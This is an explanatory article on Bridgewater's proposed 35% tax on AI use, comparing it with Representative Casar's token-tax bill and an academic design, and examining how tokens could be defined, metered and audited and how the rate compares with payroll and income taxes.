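# Bridgewater's proposed AI token tax: what it would tax, what it would raise and who would pay

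## What Bridgewater proposed

Bridgewater Associates is an American hedge fund that manages more than $100 billion for large institutions. In 2026 its leaders proposed that the United States tax the use of artificial intelligence through a "token tax", named after the units of text that AI companies count when they bill customers. The rate would be 35%. Bridgewater estimates that the tax could raise as much as $600 billion by 2030, which could mean in 2030 alone or over all the years up to it. It wants the government to use the money to buy shares in leading AI companies and give them to citizens. The New York Post reported on the plan on October 5, and Hedgeweek's *Bridgewater calls for AI tax and public ownership to spread benefits* set out the figures a day later.

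Greg Jensen, the firm's managing chief investment officer, prefers shares to a universal basic income (regular cash payments from the government to everyone) because shares would give politicians less say over when and how people benefit. Bridgewater also objects that the tax system favors AI over human workers, who pay payroll tax on their wages, the US tax that funds Social Security and Medicare. It suggests using some of the revenue to cut taxes on workers and support people who lose their jobs to automation. Hedgeweek doesn't report how much would go to these uses and how much to buying shares.

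### Tokens, inference and how companies sell AI

A token is the unit of text or other data that an AI model reads or produces. A short, common English word is usually one token, and a long or rare word is split into several. When someone sends a request to a chatbot, software splits the request into tokens. The model computes which tokens are likely to come next, adds one of them to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference. Training is the earlier work of building the model from data. A tax on AI use falls on inference, so a company could spend a billion dollars training a model and owe nothing until people started to use it.

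AI companies already count tokens. Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who has his own plan to tax tokens, pointed out in The American Prospect that the companies track usage to know what to charge their largest customers. Those customers, mostly businesses and software developers, connect their own programs to a model and pay by the token, usually at a higher price for output than for input.

Suppose a law firm sends a model a contract of 50,000 tokens and gets back a summary of 2,000. At hypothetical prices of $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, the reading costs 10 cents and the writing 2 cents. A 35% tax on the 12 cents comes to a little over 4 cents.

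Other users' payments depend little on how many tokens they use. A subscriber might pay $20 a month for a chatbot whether she asks ten questions or a thousand, up to any limit the company sets, and 35% of her subscription is $7 either way. Someone on a free service pays nothing, so 35% of his payment is zero, even though the model also processes tokens for him.

Hedgeweek describes a 35% levy on AI usage but does not specify what the 35% applies to. The natural reading is the price, since a percentage of a number of tokens would not be a sum of money. That would make "token tax" a slightly misleading name, because a tax on the price would be calculated from the invoice, and tokens would have to be counted only where the invoice depends on their number.

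The term "token tax" predates Bridgewater's plan. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper first posted in March, defined token taxes as "usage-based surcharges on model inference applied at the point of sale". They presented the idea as a successor to earlier proposals for taxing robots. Their concerns overlap with Bridgewater's that automation could shrink what governments can tax, lower living standards and leave citizens with less power. Under their definition, the tax falls due when a customer buys the use of a model, a detail missing from press accounts of Bridgewater's plan.

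### When the proposal appeared

Press coverage of the tax dates from October, but the proposal is probably two months older. HedgeCo.Net's *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI "Token Tax"* (2026) traces it to "a recent paper" in which Jensen, chief executive Nir Bar Dea and other senior executives called for immediate policy action, but doesn't give the paper's title or date. The only entry that fits on Bridgewater's *Research & Insights* page is "Our Thoughts on What Is Likely the Most Important Policy Decision of Our Lifetime", dated August 4, 2026, by Jensen, Bar Dea, Danny DeBois and Alexa Rozario. The firm's summary includes the phrase "why immediate policy action is necessary", which is close to HedgeCo.Net's wording.

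The tax itself very likely dates from August 4, but the 35% and $600 billion figures are harder to date. Bridgewater's summary of the paper doesn't mention a tax, a rate or a sum of money. HedgeCo.Net appears to treat the token tax as one of the paper's ideas, but both it and Hedgeweek credit the figures to Bridgewater in general. The firm's executives could have put the figures in the paper, or supplied them later, in their talks in Washington or to the Post. Both trade reports relay the Post, so their agreement on 35% is not independent confirmation. Anyone citing the plan can safely date the paper to August and the figures to the coverage of early October.

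The paper was the start of a campaign that ran through the autumn. The dates below come from the trade press and from Bridgewater's own lists, chiefly its *Greg Jensen* page and the news list on its home page.

| Date (2026) | Who | What |
|---|---|---|
| August 4 | Jensen, Bar Dea, DeBois, Rozario | Paper calling for immediate policy action on AI |
| August 14 | Bar Dea, Jensen | Guest essay in The New York Times, partly on whether AI's benefits will be broadly shared |
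| August 27 | Jensen, Bar Dea, Jim Haskel | Recorded conversation on regulating AI, a possible major safety incident, and preparing for job losses |
| September 11 | Jensen | Discussion of AI-caused disasters and the regulations he thinks necessary now |
| September 17 | Jensen | Interview with The Information on the concentration of computing power |
| October 5 | New York Post | Report on the firm's talks with policymakers of both parties |
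| October 6 | Hedgeweek, HedgeCo.Net | Trade reports with the 35% rate and the $600 billion estimate |
| October 26 | Bar Dea, Jensen | Guest essay in The Economist answering skeptics of AI regulation |

Bridgewater's one- or two-sentence descriptions of its own items cover regulation, safety, job losses and concentrated power without using the word "tax". That may only be because they are so short, but it suggests the tax was a smaller part of Bridgewater's case than the October headlines made it seem.

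### Why the firm wants action now

In its summary of the August paper, Bridgewater warns of widespread disruption of society and catastrophic safety accidents. The tax is a response to the disruption and would do little about accidents.

In *Assessing AI's Near-Term Effects on the Labor Market*, an earlier excerpt from Bridgewater's research for clients, Jensen saw a "relatively balanced employment picture" and strong growth in the US. He called job losses from AI "one of the most plausible downside risks". The tax is therefore a precaution against job losses that Bridgewater thinks might happen, and the case for it has to rest on the harm that delay would do.

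Jensen and Bar Dea warn that dealing with the disruption could be considerably harder once businesses and society have come to rely on AI, according to Hedgeweek. The report doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that a company that has already let staff go and rebuilt its work around untaxed AI has more to lose from a new 35% charge than a company that knew of the charge when it made its plans, so it will fight the charge harder. The people it let go will also have received nothing from the tax.

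Acting early also has a downside, which the firm described to clients in a note on July 27, eight days before the paper came out. Jensen and his fellow co-chief investment officers, Bob Prince and Karen Karniol-Tambour, wrote that regulation had a crucial role in preventing harm. But they said it could also destabilize the cycle of investment in AI, either by reducing the return on capital or by making the long run harder to predict, Reuters reported. The same reasoning applies to a 35% tax, which would reduce the return on AI investment to the extent that AI companies couldn't pass it on to their customers.

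The case for taxing AI before job losses appear depends on how fast they come, if they come. If they build up over ten or fifteen years, Congress could wait to legislate until employment figures showed damage, and a tax passed in 2027 would mostly have burdened useful investment in the meantime. If they come within two or three years, a bill drafted after the layoffs would be late. Bridgewater's argument requires only that fast losses be likely enough to justify insuring against them, given the AI use and investment the tax would discourage.

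The package has two other parts, neither of which raises money. Bridgewater wants extra oversight of companies that control more than about 5% of US or global AI computing capacity, much like the stricter supervision of banks whose failure would endanger the whole financial system. It also wants officials to regularly interview employees of AI laboratories about the risks of new models and what the laboratories are doing about them. Congress could pass the tax or either of these proposals on its own.

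### Bridgewater's interests

Bridgewater would itself pay the tax, which would raise costs at AIA Labs, its in-house AI group. Jensen oversees the group, which aims to use AI to earn returns in the market, as Bridgewater's *Artificial Intelligence* page explains. The firm has acknowledged that it would be subject to the taxes and regulations it recommends, according to HedgeCo.Net.

Bridgewater also has investments in the sector. Observers quoted by the Post noted that smoother, less contested adoption of AI could benefit those investments. The share purchases might too, because a buyer spending hundreds of billions of dollars on a handful of companies would tend to push up their stock prices, benefiting existing shareholders. The tax would have the opposite effect, because some of it would come out of the same companies' profits. Which effect is larger depends on who ends up bearing the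 tax. Neither trade report gives the size of Bridgewater's AI holdings or its own spending on AI, so readers can't tell from them whether the firm would gain overall. Hedge funds can also bet on falling prices, which makes the overall effect even harder to estimate.

One of the firm's own forecasts complicates the picture. In the recording that accompanies Bridgewater's *A Critical Time for AI* (2026), from July 28, Jensen argued that growing safety risks make the case for regulation. He also told listeners that the leading AI laboratories faced a looming crunch for capital, along with competition from cheaper models. A week later came the paper to which HedgeCo.Net traces the plan for large public purchases of AI shares. Critics have asked whether such purchases would amount to further public support for the industry, and the question has more bite if the industry is about to run short of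 money. (Whether the purchases would relieve the shortage depends on whether the government buys new shares from the companies or existing ones from other investors.)

Jensen may also have a less financial motive. His biography on the firm's site mentions his charitable work around the safe development of AI and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. He may believe what he says about the risks, and his firm may also stand to gain. The firm's interest matters most when judging the $600 billion figure, because it is Bridgewater's own estimate and neither trade report shows how the firm calculated it.

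### Where the plan stands politically

As of early December 2026, there is no sign that any government has enacted Bridgewater's plan or formally taken it up. HedgeCo.Net wrote on October 6 that the firm had moved from research to "actively lobbying", but both it and Hedgeweek describe informal discussions and name no politician who took part. HedgeCo.Net left open whether the ideas would find sponsors in Congress or "remain a thought experiment". The later entries on Bridgewater's news list are essays, talks and interviews, and none mentions a bill or a hearing.

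A separate proposal to tax tokens has got further. Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, a group of left-leaning Democrats, proposed a bill in August. *NY Times: The AI Token Tax*, on TaxProf Blog, excerpts an interview with him about it from the New York Times's DealBook newsletter, which noted that Bill Gates had just suggested taxing tokens too. Casar's bill would create an excise tax, which is a tax on a particular kind of good or service. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports that the revenue would pay for housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care.

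The two plans tax roughly the same thing for different reasons. Casar wrote in The American Prospect that he wants the tax to slow job losses and pay for a jobs program. If companies responded to his tax by using much less AI, he could count that as partial success. Under Bridgewater's plan, the same response would mostly be a loss, because the government would have less money to buy shares, and the shares would be in companies with fewer customers. A legislator who borrows from both plans has to decide which purpose the tax serves, since a rate that suits one may be wrong for the other.

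Interest in taxing AI crosses party lines. *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth* (Michel, 2026), a hostile survey from the libertarian Cato Institute, lists President Trump, who wants AI companies to give "something back to the public", and the Republican senator Josh Hawley, who has expressed openness to taxation. On the left, it lists Representative Ro Khanna, who called for a token tax before Bridgewater's paper appeared, and Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants the public to own half of the biggest AI companies. Michel thinks such taxes would hurt the workers their supporters want to help. In his account, the four politicians share little beyond the general aim. He attributes a token tax only to Khanna, and Sanders's goal is closer to what Bridgewater would do with the money than to how it would raise it.

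## Defining and measuring the AI use to be taxed

Hedgeweek's description of Bridgewater's proposal says only that the tax would apply to "AI usage". A statute would have to specify which systems count as AI, whose use counts, and what the government would collect when nobody pays for the use.

Two of Bridgewater's other statements suggest that it wants to tax the AI that businesses use, and not only consumers' chatbots. Its complaint about payroll tax concerns work that people do mostly for businesses. It has also accepted that it would pay the tax itself, and a hedge fund uses AI only as a business. One academic design exempts business customers, but such an exemption would be hard to reconcile with either statement.

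The 35% rate is ambiguous. Suppose an AI company wants to keep $10 from a sale. If the tax is a markup on the company's price, the customer pays $13.50 and the government gets $3.50. If the tax is 35% of everything the company collects, the company has to charge $15.38 to keep $10, and the government gets $5.38, equal to a 54% markup. Irwin and colleagues chose a markup for their own token tax, so a 10% rate adds 10 cents to $1 of tokens. Most people will also assume that "35%" means a markup, because American sales taxes work that way, but a bill would have to specify it.

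### A share of the price or a fixed charge

A percentage tax takes a share of the price, while a per-unit tax takes a fixed sum for each token. The two can collect the same amount when a law passes. For example, at a price of $10 per million tokens, a 35% tax collects as much as a fixed charge of $3.50 per million. If the price then falls to $2, the percentage tax collects only 70 cents, while the fixed charge still collects $3.50, or 175% of the price.

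If the seller adds the whole tax to the bill, customers initially pay $13.50 per million tokens under either tax. After the price cut, they pay $2.70 with the percentage tax, a drop of 80%, and $5.50 with the fixed charge, a drop of 59%. Congress would have to keep lowering a fixed charge to stop it from becoming a larger share of the price as prices fall.

A fixed charge also taxes cheaper models at a higher rate. A charge of $3.50 per million tokens is a 7% tax on a top model priced at $50 per million and a 700% tax on a small model priced at 50 cents. Someone who worries about AI replacing skilled workers would probably want the more capable model taxed more heavily, but a fixed charge puts the higher rate on the small one.

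The same problem arises within a single model, because reading and writing have different prices. When the law firm sends a 50,000-token contract and gets back a 2,000-token summary, it pays 12 cents, and a flat tax of $1 per million tokens adds 5.2 cents, or 43%. If the firm instead sends 2,000 tokens of instructions and gets back a 50,000-token draft, it pays 50.4 cents plus the same 5.2 cents in tax, about 10%. A drafter could set separate tax rates for reading and writing, but then both rates would have to be kept up to date for every class of model.

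The case for a fixed charge is that price cuts don't reduce it. Under the percentage tax, if the price falls from $10 to $2, use has to grow fivefold to keep revenue the same. A fixed charge also works where there is no price, and companies can't lower it by shifting part of the price to another line of the invoice.

Irwin and colleagues rely on this kind of stability when they compare their tax with a tax on FLOPs, the basic arithmetic operations a computer performs. They concede that FLOPs may be easier to audit. But suppose a company improves its model so that it needs half as many operations to write 1,000 tokens of website code. The FLOP tax halves, even though the code replaces as much human work as before, while the token tax stays the same. This argument is sound for a fixed charge per token, but their tax is a percentage of the bill, so if the company halves its price to reflect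 the saving, their tax halves too.

### Why tokens make a poor unit of tax

AI companies decide for themselves what a token is, whereas a gallon of gasoline is the same at every pump. Each company splits text with its own software, called a tokenizer, so the number of tokens in the same sentence varies from one company to the next.

That gives companies an easy way to reduce the tax if it is a fixed charge per token. Suppose a company redesigns its tokenizer so that a page of text takes 750 tokens instead of 1,000, and raises its price per token by a third. Customers pay the same as before, but the fixed charge on the page falls by a quarter. A percentage tax would stay the same because the customer's bill hasn't changed.

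Irwin and colleagues aren't very concerned about differences between tokenizers, because they expect the tax to push companies toward efficient ones that use less energy. They are partly right, because a model that writes a page in fewer tokens takes fewer steps to do it. But the company would pay less tax even if the energy saving was small.

Irwin and colleagues take differences between languages more seriously. Tokenizers built mainly on English text tend to break other languages into more pieces, so under a fixed charge per token, a family would pay more tax to ask the same question in Hindi than in English. A percentage tax would keep that gap in proportion to the price but wouldn't remove it, because customers who pay by the token already pay more in those languages. Irwin and colleagues propose a separate rate for each family of models, adjusted for language. This would replace the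 single tax rate with a long schedule that officials would have to revise whenever a company released a new model.

Many models generate reasoning tokens before they answer, and the company may hide these from the customer. A 200-token answer might have 5,000 tokens of reasoning behind it. If the company lists the reasoning tokens on the invoice, both a percentage tax and a fixed charge per token apply to them, though the customer can't verify the count. If the company instead charges more for the visible answer, a percentage tax still captures the value of the reasoning, but a fixed charge per billed token misses 5,000 of the 5,200 tokens.

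Companies also have an incentive to report a high count of hidden tokens to customers and a low one to the tax office. With a percentage tax, a company that inflates its customers' bills also raises its own tax. The percentage tax is therefore the better choice for anything with a price.

### Which uses the tax would reach

The law has to define AI before it can tax it. Michael Ahn, a public policy scholar quoted in Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*, thinks governments need to define the AI industry, then measure its output and revenue, before they settle on a tax. A loose definition could include spam filters and route planners. The AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which Casar introduced with Representatives Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs, avoids this by taxing only foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. According to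 Digital Policy Alert's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act (HB 10044) was introduced* (2026), the bill covers those who develop such a model or sell access to one. It presumably wouldn't cover a bank's purpose-built fraud detector.

Paid access for developers is the simplest use to tax, because the AI company sends an invoice and can add the tax to it. Customers keep the same invoice to deduct the cost from their own taxable income, so a seller that understates its sales risks being contradicted by its customers' records. Companies trying to avoid the tax would mostly relabel their charges. For example, a company could halve its token price and make up the difference with a "support contract". Cloud companies also sell access to models that other companies built, so the tax needs a rule for which sale counts. Without one, the government would tax the same tokens twice or miss them.

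Subscriptions are equally well recorded, since the company knows what each subscriber paid. But a heavy user on a $20 plan might use tokens that would cost a developer $200, so she would owe $7 in tax and the developer $70. Some developers would move their work onto subscriptions, as far as the companies' usage limits allowed.

Users of free services pay nothing, so the law would have to tax the company, either on its advertising income or on an estimate of what the free use is worth. The company's accounts show its total advertising income, but when an AI answer appears above ordinary search results, they don't show how much of the page's advertising income the answer earned. The company would attribute as little to the answer as it could. An estimate of the value of free use would multiply the tokens used by the price charged to paying customers. If a service had 100 million free users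 who each consumed $1 worth of tokens a month, the company would owe $420 million a year at a 35% rate, and it could reduce the tax by offering those users less. The only record of their use would be the company's own logs.

When AI is built into other software, it can be unclear how much of the price is for the AI. If a maker of accounting software adds an AI assistant and raises its price from $20 to $25, the assistant may be worth $5, or less, or more. If the software maker buys its tokens from an AI company, the government can tax the invoiced purchase instead. The tax then falls on the wholesale cost of the tokens, which may be well below what customers pay for the feature. If the software maker runs its own model, there is no purchase to tax. The law could use the price at which the company sells the assistant separately, but a company that wanted to avoid the tax would stop selling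 it separately.

AI companies also use their own models for work such as writing code and running experiments. No money changes hands, so the law would have to base the tax on an assumed price. It could use the public list price for released models, but unreleased models have no list price, and the companies' most advanced internal work may well run on them. It is also hard to separate inference from training. When a company has one model write practice problems to train the next, it is running inference, so a tax on all inference would also fall on some of the training that the tax is supposed to exempt. If the law exempted research to prevent this, companies would have an incentive to classify their internal use as research.

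Open-weight models are even harder to tax. A company that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines pays nobody per token, so there is no seller to collect the tax. Only the company itself could pay it. Its records would show what it spent on chips and electricity, but a tax inspector couldn't tell from an electricity bill whether the chips were answering customers' questions or rendering films. Use is easier to measure when a company rents its chips instead of owning them. Irwin and colleagues point out that large cloud companies already collect data on how much computing their customers use and whether it goes to training or inference.

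Foreign models pose a milder version of this problem. Irwin and colleagues would tax tokens in the country where the company bills the user, so an American AI company couldn't escape the tax by moving its data centers to Ireland. A foreign company with no American office might ignore the tax. Congress could then make American business customers report and pay it themselves, based on their own books, as states do when their residents buy from out-of-state sellers that don't collect sales tax. A multinational could still avoid the tax by having a foreign subsidiary buy the tokens and send the results home. Consumers with cheap foreign subscriptions would mostly not pay, though each would owe little.

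Under the same billing rule, American companies' sales abroad would be for other countries to tax. Press reports don't say whether Bridgewater's $600 billion includes those sales. If the US taxed them anyway, foreign customers could face two token taxes on the same purchase. If it didn't, it would be accepting that other countries may tax American AI. That could be awkward for a government that, as Irwin and colleagues recount, threatened tariffs against countries that wouldn't drop their taxes on American digital companies.

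### What the written designs say

Irwin and colleagues' paper and the Casar bill are both much more detailed than the press accounts of Bridgewater's plan. The table uses the June 2026 version of the paper. For the bill, it relies on the sponsors' description, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), and a fuller summary, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, from PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation.

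| | Bridgewater, as reported | Irwin and colleagues | Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | "AI usage" | Price billed for tokens | Market value of tokens, or AI sales |
| Rate | 35% | 10% as an example; varies by model and language | 2% of token value or 3% of sales, whichever is more; both rise with unemployment |
| Who pays | Not stated | AI companies above a revenue threshold | Large AI companies; some users of open-weight models |
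| Use by businesses | Apparently taxed | Exempt | Taxed |
| Models on a company's own machines | Not stated | Unsolved | Taxed if the company uses them to cut workforce costs |

The biggest difference is over business use. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption. They would exempt, for example, a chatbot that one business sells to another, because they say taxing business purchases would distort the development of AI. Anthropic has floated a similar tax, on tokens sold to end users, according to Transformer.

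Exempting business purchases fits poorly with the rest of their case. The robot taxes they want to build on are meant to stop the tax system from rewarding companies that replace workers with machines. Yet if an insurer replaces its claims staff with an AI system bought from another company, the exemption appears to cover the purchase, so the insurer would still be rewarded. The exemption wouldn't address Bridgewater's complaint about payroll tax either. Whoever drafts the tax has to choose between exempting business purchases and taxing the AI that takes jobs, because the two largely overlap. The exemption would also need enforcement, since a freelancer can use the same account for work and for planning a holiday.

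Casar's bill taxes business use, which it measures in two ways. Each year a company calculates 2% of the fair market value of the tokens it processed and 3% of what it received for AI services, then pays whichever is larger. Osmonbekov gives the same rates and adds that the second figure includes certain dealings with affiliated companies. Including these should make it harder to hide sales by routing them through a subsidiary at an artificially low price.

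Casar told the New York Times, in the interview that TaxProf Blog excerpted, that the double measurement is meant to stop companies from gaming the tax by redefining tokens. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that the bill defines tokens as discrete units of data, which leaves plenty of room to do so. But the bill taxes the tokens' value, not their number, and a company that makes its tokens bigger also makes each one worth more. The double measurement is more useful against other kinds of avoidance. The value of the tokens stays in the base if a company shifts its charges from tokens to support contracts, and its sales can still be taxed if it disputes that value.

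For ordinary paid use, the "token tax" in Casar's bill is a 3% tax on sales. A company owes the larger of 2% of the value of its tokens and 3% of its AI sales, so the token measure applies only when its tokens are worth more than 150% of those sales. A company with $10 billion of AI sales, all charged by the token at market prices, would owe $300 million, because the sales measure gives that amount and the token measure gives only $200 million.

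The token measure would determine the tax for a company that gives a lot of AI away, sells subscriptions far below the value of what subscribers use, or uses its own models heavily. It might also do so for one that offers deep discounts. If the government values tokens at list price and a company's customers pay half of that, the company would owe 4% of sales under the token measure instead of 3%. According to PolicyRisk, the Treasury would write the rules with the Commerce and Labor departments, and the definition of fair market value would be one of the most valuable things for companies to lobby over.

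Descriptions of the token measure differ, which leaves it unclear whether free and internal use would count. PolicyRisk says the measure covers tokens "processed", which would include both, while Casar's office says it covers the tokens that companies "sell", which would seem to include neither. The bill's official purpose, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), is to tax "artificial intelligence token usage", which fits the broader reading better. If the measure covered only tokens sold, it would rarely exceed the sales measure, and there would be little reason to have it. PolicyRisk adds that the bill excludes some research and nonprofit uses, so some of the companies' internal work might go untaxed under either reading.

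*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, lists an "AI revenue tax" as number 16 and the token tax as number 17. It outlines options without recommending one, although Casar's press release names Ramzanali among the supporters of Casar's bill. If Bridgewater's 35% applies to the price, its plan fits number 16 at least as well as number 17. Casar's bill combines the two. Ramzanali classes both as taxes that fall on AI companies and their business customers, and separates them from "automation taxes", such as a charge on layoffs, which fall on employers.

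Casar's rule for open-weight models belongs with the automation taxes, because the company running the model pays only if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. That depends on its staffing rather than its tokens. Economist Spencer Bastani told Transformer that it is hard to define whether a robot replaces labor or merely makes capital more productive, and the same is true of software. Suppose an insurer installs an open-weight model and, over the next two years, doesn't replace twenty claims handlers who retire. The model may have cut its workforce costs, or business may have been slow. If the insurer instead keeps all its staff but handles a quarter more claims, it is unclear whether it would otherwise have hired more people. The insurer knows more about this than any inspector, and it has an incentive to give whichever answer lowers its tax.

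### Is metering practical?

Critics of Bridgewater's plan have questioned whether the government could practically meter AI use for tax purposes, according to HedgeCo.Net. Casar's point in The American Prospect about the companies' billing records answers this objection for large paying customers. Companies can also count the tokens used by free users and their own staff, but taxing this unpaid use is difficult because nobody outside the company can check the count and there is no sale to set a price.

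Irwin and colleagues propose a way to check the token counts that AI companies report. Compute providers, the companies whose data centers run the models, would act as go-betweens for AI companies and the government. A provider would first compare an AI company's reported count with the provider's own independent logs. If that failed, it would charge a "norm" based on the average number of tokens that type of model uses per request. As a last resort, auditors would get access to the model's inner workings to see exactly how many tokens it produced.

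They acknowledge that the first two stages don't work yet. Verifying a token count from outside a model and setting the norms are both still research problems, so for now the scheme would depend on the last resort. They expect that stage to be the hardest to put into law, because AI companies regard the inner workings of their models as trade secrets.

The norms also leave room for companies to underreport their token use. Irwin and colleagues borrow the idea from Norway, which taxes oil at an official price so that companies can't understate what they sold it for. Officials can measure the number of barrels, so only the price is in doubt, whereas the number of tokens is uncertain and varies enormously from one request to the next. If the norm is 2,000 tokens and a company's service uses 10,000, the company can report 2,000, attract no suspicion and pay a fifth of what it owes.

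The go-between would also be missing in some of the most important cases. Google, for example, runs its models in its own data centers. Irwin and colleagues say that a company that is both the AI company and the compute provider would have the same duties, but it would then be checking its own figures.

A percentage tax needs token audits only for free and internal use. For paid use, if a company bills a customer for 10,000 tokens and reports 5,000 to the government, auditors can find the discrepancy in its invoices and bank statements. Tax authorities have long experience of finding hidden sales. For free and internal use, a law could start from the company's logs, value the tokens at list price and set heavy penalties for false reports. The estimates would be rough, and companies would argue over the price of unreleased models for years, but tax authorities already make similar estimates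 when one branch of a multinational sells to another.

Each layer of auditing should be judged by how much extra revenue it brings in for its cost. By that measure, an audit of invoices looks cheap, while a norm for every model in every language probably doesn't. Irwin and colleagues answer the objection that all this would be a "bureaucratic nightmare" by saying that the costs would be small beside the tax revenue governments stand to lose as AI replaces workers. But if a token tax recovered only a small part of that revenue, the size of the loss wouldn't justify the cost of the bureaucracy.

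Muresiano (2026), in *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, opposes special taxes on tokens and computing. Leddy reports that three analysts at the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favors a neutral tax code, argue that taxing the resulting profits is a better way to capture AI's gains. A tax on profits wouldn't require the government to define AI or measure its use. Unlike a tax on use, however, it would miss much of the industry for now, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI aren't profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax, as Ramzanali points out.

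Another way to avoid metering tokens is to tax something physical. Representative Andrea Salinas has proposed a charge of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on the electricity used by data centers with more than 1 megawatt of capacity. This would cover free use, internal use and rented open-weight models, and electricity use is already metered. But it would also apply to email and video storage, and it would miss a company running an open-weight model on a few machines in its own office. A tax on AI chips, which is also on Ramzanali's list, would cover those machines, but it would charge the same for a chip that ran all year as for one that sat idle.

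For machines that a company owns, Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips, along with secure hardware that could report how its owner was using it. Neither is ready to support a tax, and they list both as subjects for research. Untaxed use on company-owned machines is the gap most likely to defeat a 35% tax, because a company that buys tokens can legally avoid the tax by switching to a model it runs itself, and it saves more by switching when the rate is higher. A company that spends $1 million a year on tokens would save $30,000 by avoiding a 3% tax like Casar's, hardly enough to justify buying and maintaining its own machines. At 35% it would save $350,000, enough to pay for an engineer and some of the hardware.

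## Choosing the rate

Bridgewater argues that AI should not have a tax advantage over workers. This supports some tax on AI but does not establish how high it should be. Neither HedgeCo.Net nor Hedgeweek gives the firm's reason for choosing 35%. One way to test that rate is to compare it with the tax on a wage.

### How 35% compares with the tax on a wage

The employer and the worker each pay 6.2% of the wage for Social Security, up to a cap that will be $192,300 in 2027, according to *Social Security can't be the only priority* (Schrager, 2026). Each also pays 1.45% for Medicare, with no cap. On a $100,000 wage, each owes $7,650, for a total of $15,300. The worker costs the employer $107,650, and payroll tax is about 14% of that.

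If the employer instead buys $100,000 of AI services and the 35% tax is added to that price, the tax is $35,000, or 26% of the $135,000 total. A 17% markup would take about 14% of the total, the same share as payroll tax, so 35% is about twice as high as it should be if payroll tax is the benchmark.

But the worker also pays income tax. A single person with no children who earns $100,000 in 2026 and takes the standard deduction owes about $13,200 in federal income tax. Payroll tax brings the total to about $28,500, or 26% of what she costs her employer. Economists call this share the tax wedge. The token tax would take the same share of what an employer spends on AI. Of the $107,650 her employer spends on her, she takes home about $79,200. If the employer spent that sum on AI instead, the AI company would receive about $79,700 after the token tax.

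So 35% comes closest to matching all the federal tax on a $100,000 wage. The match may be a coincidence, and it holds only near that salary. The table shows the same calculation for two other salaries, using 2026 federal rates for a single worker without children.

| Wage | Payroll tax as share of employer's cost | Payroll and income tax as share of employer's cost | AI markup matching payroll tax | AI markup matching both |
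|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 14% | 20% | 17% | 25% |
| $100,000 | 14% | 26% | 17% | 36% |
| $400,000 | 9% | 33% | 10% | 50% |

A 35% markup is too high for AI that replaces a $40,000 call-center worker and too low for AI that replaces a $400,000 lawyer. If the 35% is instead a share of everything the AI company collects, it is about right for the lawyer but too high for the call-center worker and a $100,000 worker. State income taxes raise the matching rates. For the $100,000 worker, a state tax of 4% of her wage would raise the wedge to 30% and the matching markup to 43%.

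Social Security is a reason to set the rate lower, because a worker's contributions raise her pension and are therefore partly compulsory saving, whereas AI systems don't draw pensions. It is hard to say how much of the contributions to count as saving. At the extreme, leaving out all $12,400 of Social Security contributions on the $100,000 wage cuts the matching markup from 36% to about 18%.

### The taxes already inside an AI bill

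A bigger problem with the comparison is that the worker's $79,200 is what she has left after tax, while the AI company still has to pay its own taxes and its staff's wages out of its $79,700. The company passes most of that revenue on to other people and businesses, who owe tax on what they earn from it.

Suppose that out of each $100,000 of revenue, an AI company spends $20,000 on staff and $50,000 on computing, and keeps $30,000 as profit. (These proportions are invented.) If the same 26% wedge applies to its staff, they and the company pay about $5,300 in tax on their work. The 21% federal corporate tax takes another $6,300 from the profit. The price of the AI therefore includes about $11,600 of tax before any token tax.

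A 35% token tax would bring the total tax to $46,600, or 35% of the $135,000 that the customer pays, compared with 26% for the worker. A token tax of about 20% would make the two shares equal.

If the company makes no profit and spends the remaining $80,000 on computing, only the tax on its staff is left, and the matching rate rises to about 29%. Both figures leave out the tax that chipmakers, power companies and their employees pay, and including it would lower them. On this evidence, 35% is above the matching rate for a $100,000 worker, but how far above depends on costs that AI companies mostly don't publish.

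The customer's own income tax makes little difference, because a profitable business can deduct the AI bill and the token tax from its taxable income, just as it deducts wages and its half of payroll tax.

### Whether the tax code favors machines

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates shares Bridgewater's premise. He called for a tax on AI tokens and robots because the current system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines", according to Allwork.Space. He also expects that many jobs will disappear for good and that the government will need another source of revenue when fewer people pay income tax. Replacing that revenue is a separate reason for the tax and could justify a very different rate.

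The best-known numbers behind the premise come from a 2020 paper by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, summarized in MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026). The economists put the effective tax on labor at 25.5%, counting income tax, payroll tax and employers' contributions to benefits such as pensions and health insurance. Including the welfare payments that people lose when they work raises it to 33.5%. The effective tax on software and equipment is 5%, down from about 20% in 2000.

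About half of that fall came from changes to depreciation, the rules for deducting the cost of an investment. Companies once had to spread the deduction for a machine over several years. Since 2017 they have mostly been able to deduct the full cost of software and equipment at once, and Congress made this permanent in 2025.

Adam Michel, in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, rejects the 5% figure. He points out that companies have always deducted wages in the year they pay them, so letting them do the same with equipment treats the two equally and isn't a subsidy. Immediate deductions only shift tax into the future, and he thinks Acemoglu and his coauthors got such a low number largely because they failed to account for this. The tax code still treats some capital worse than labor, because companies have to deduct the cost of most buildings other than factories over 30 to 40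 years.

An example shows what each side has right. Suppose a company spends $100 on software that brings in $105 a year later, when the interest rate is 5%. It deducts the $100 immediately, which saves $21 in corporate tax, and a year later it pays 21% of $105, or $22.05. At 5% interest, $22.05 next year is worth $21 today, so the company pays no net tax, in today's money, on an ordinary return. If the software had brought in $150, the net tax would have been about $9.

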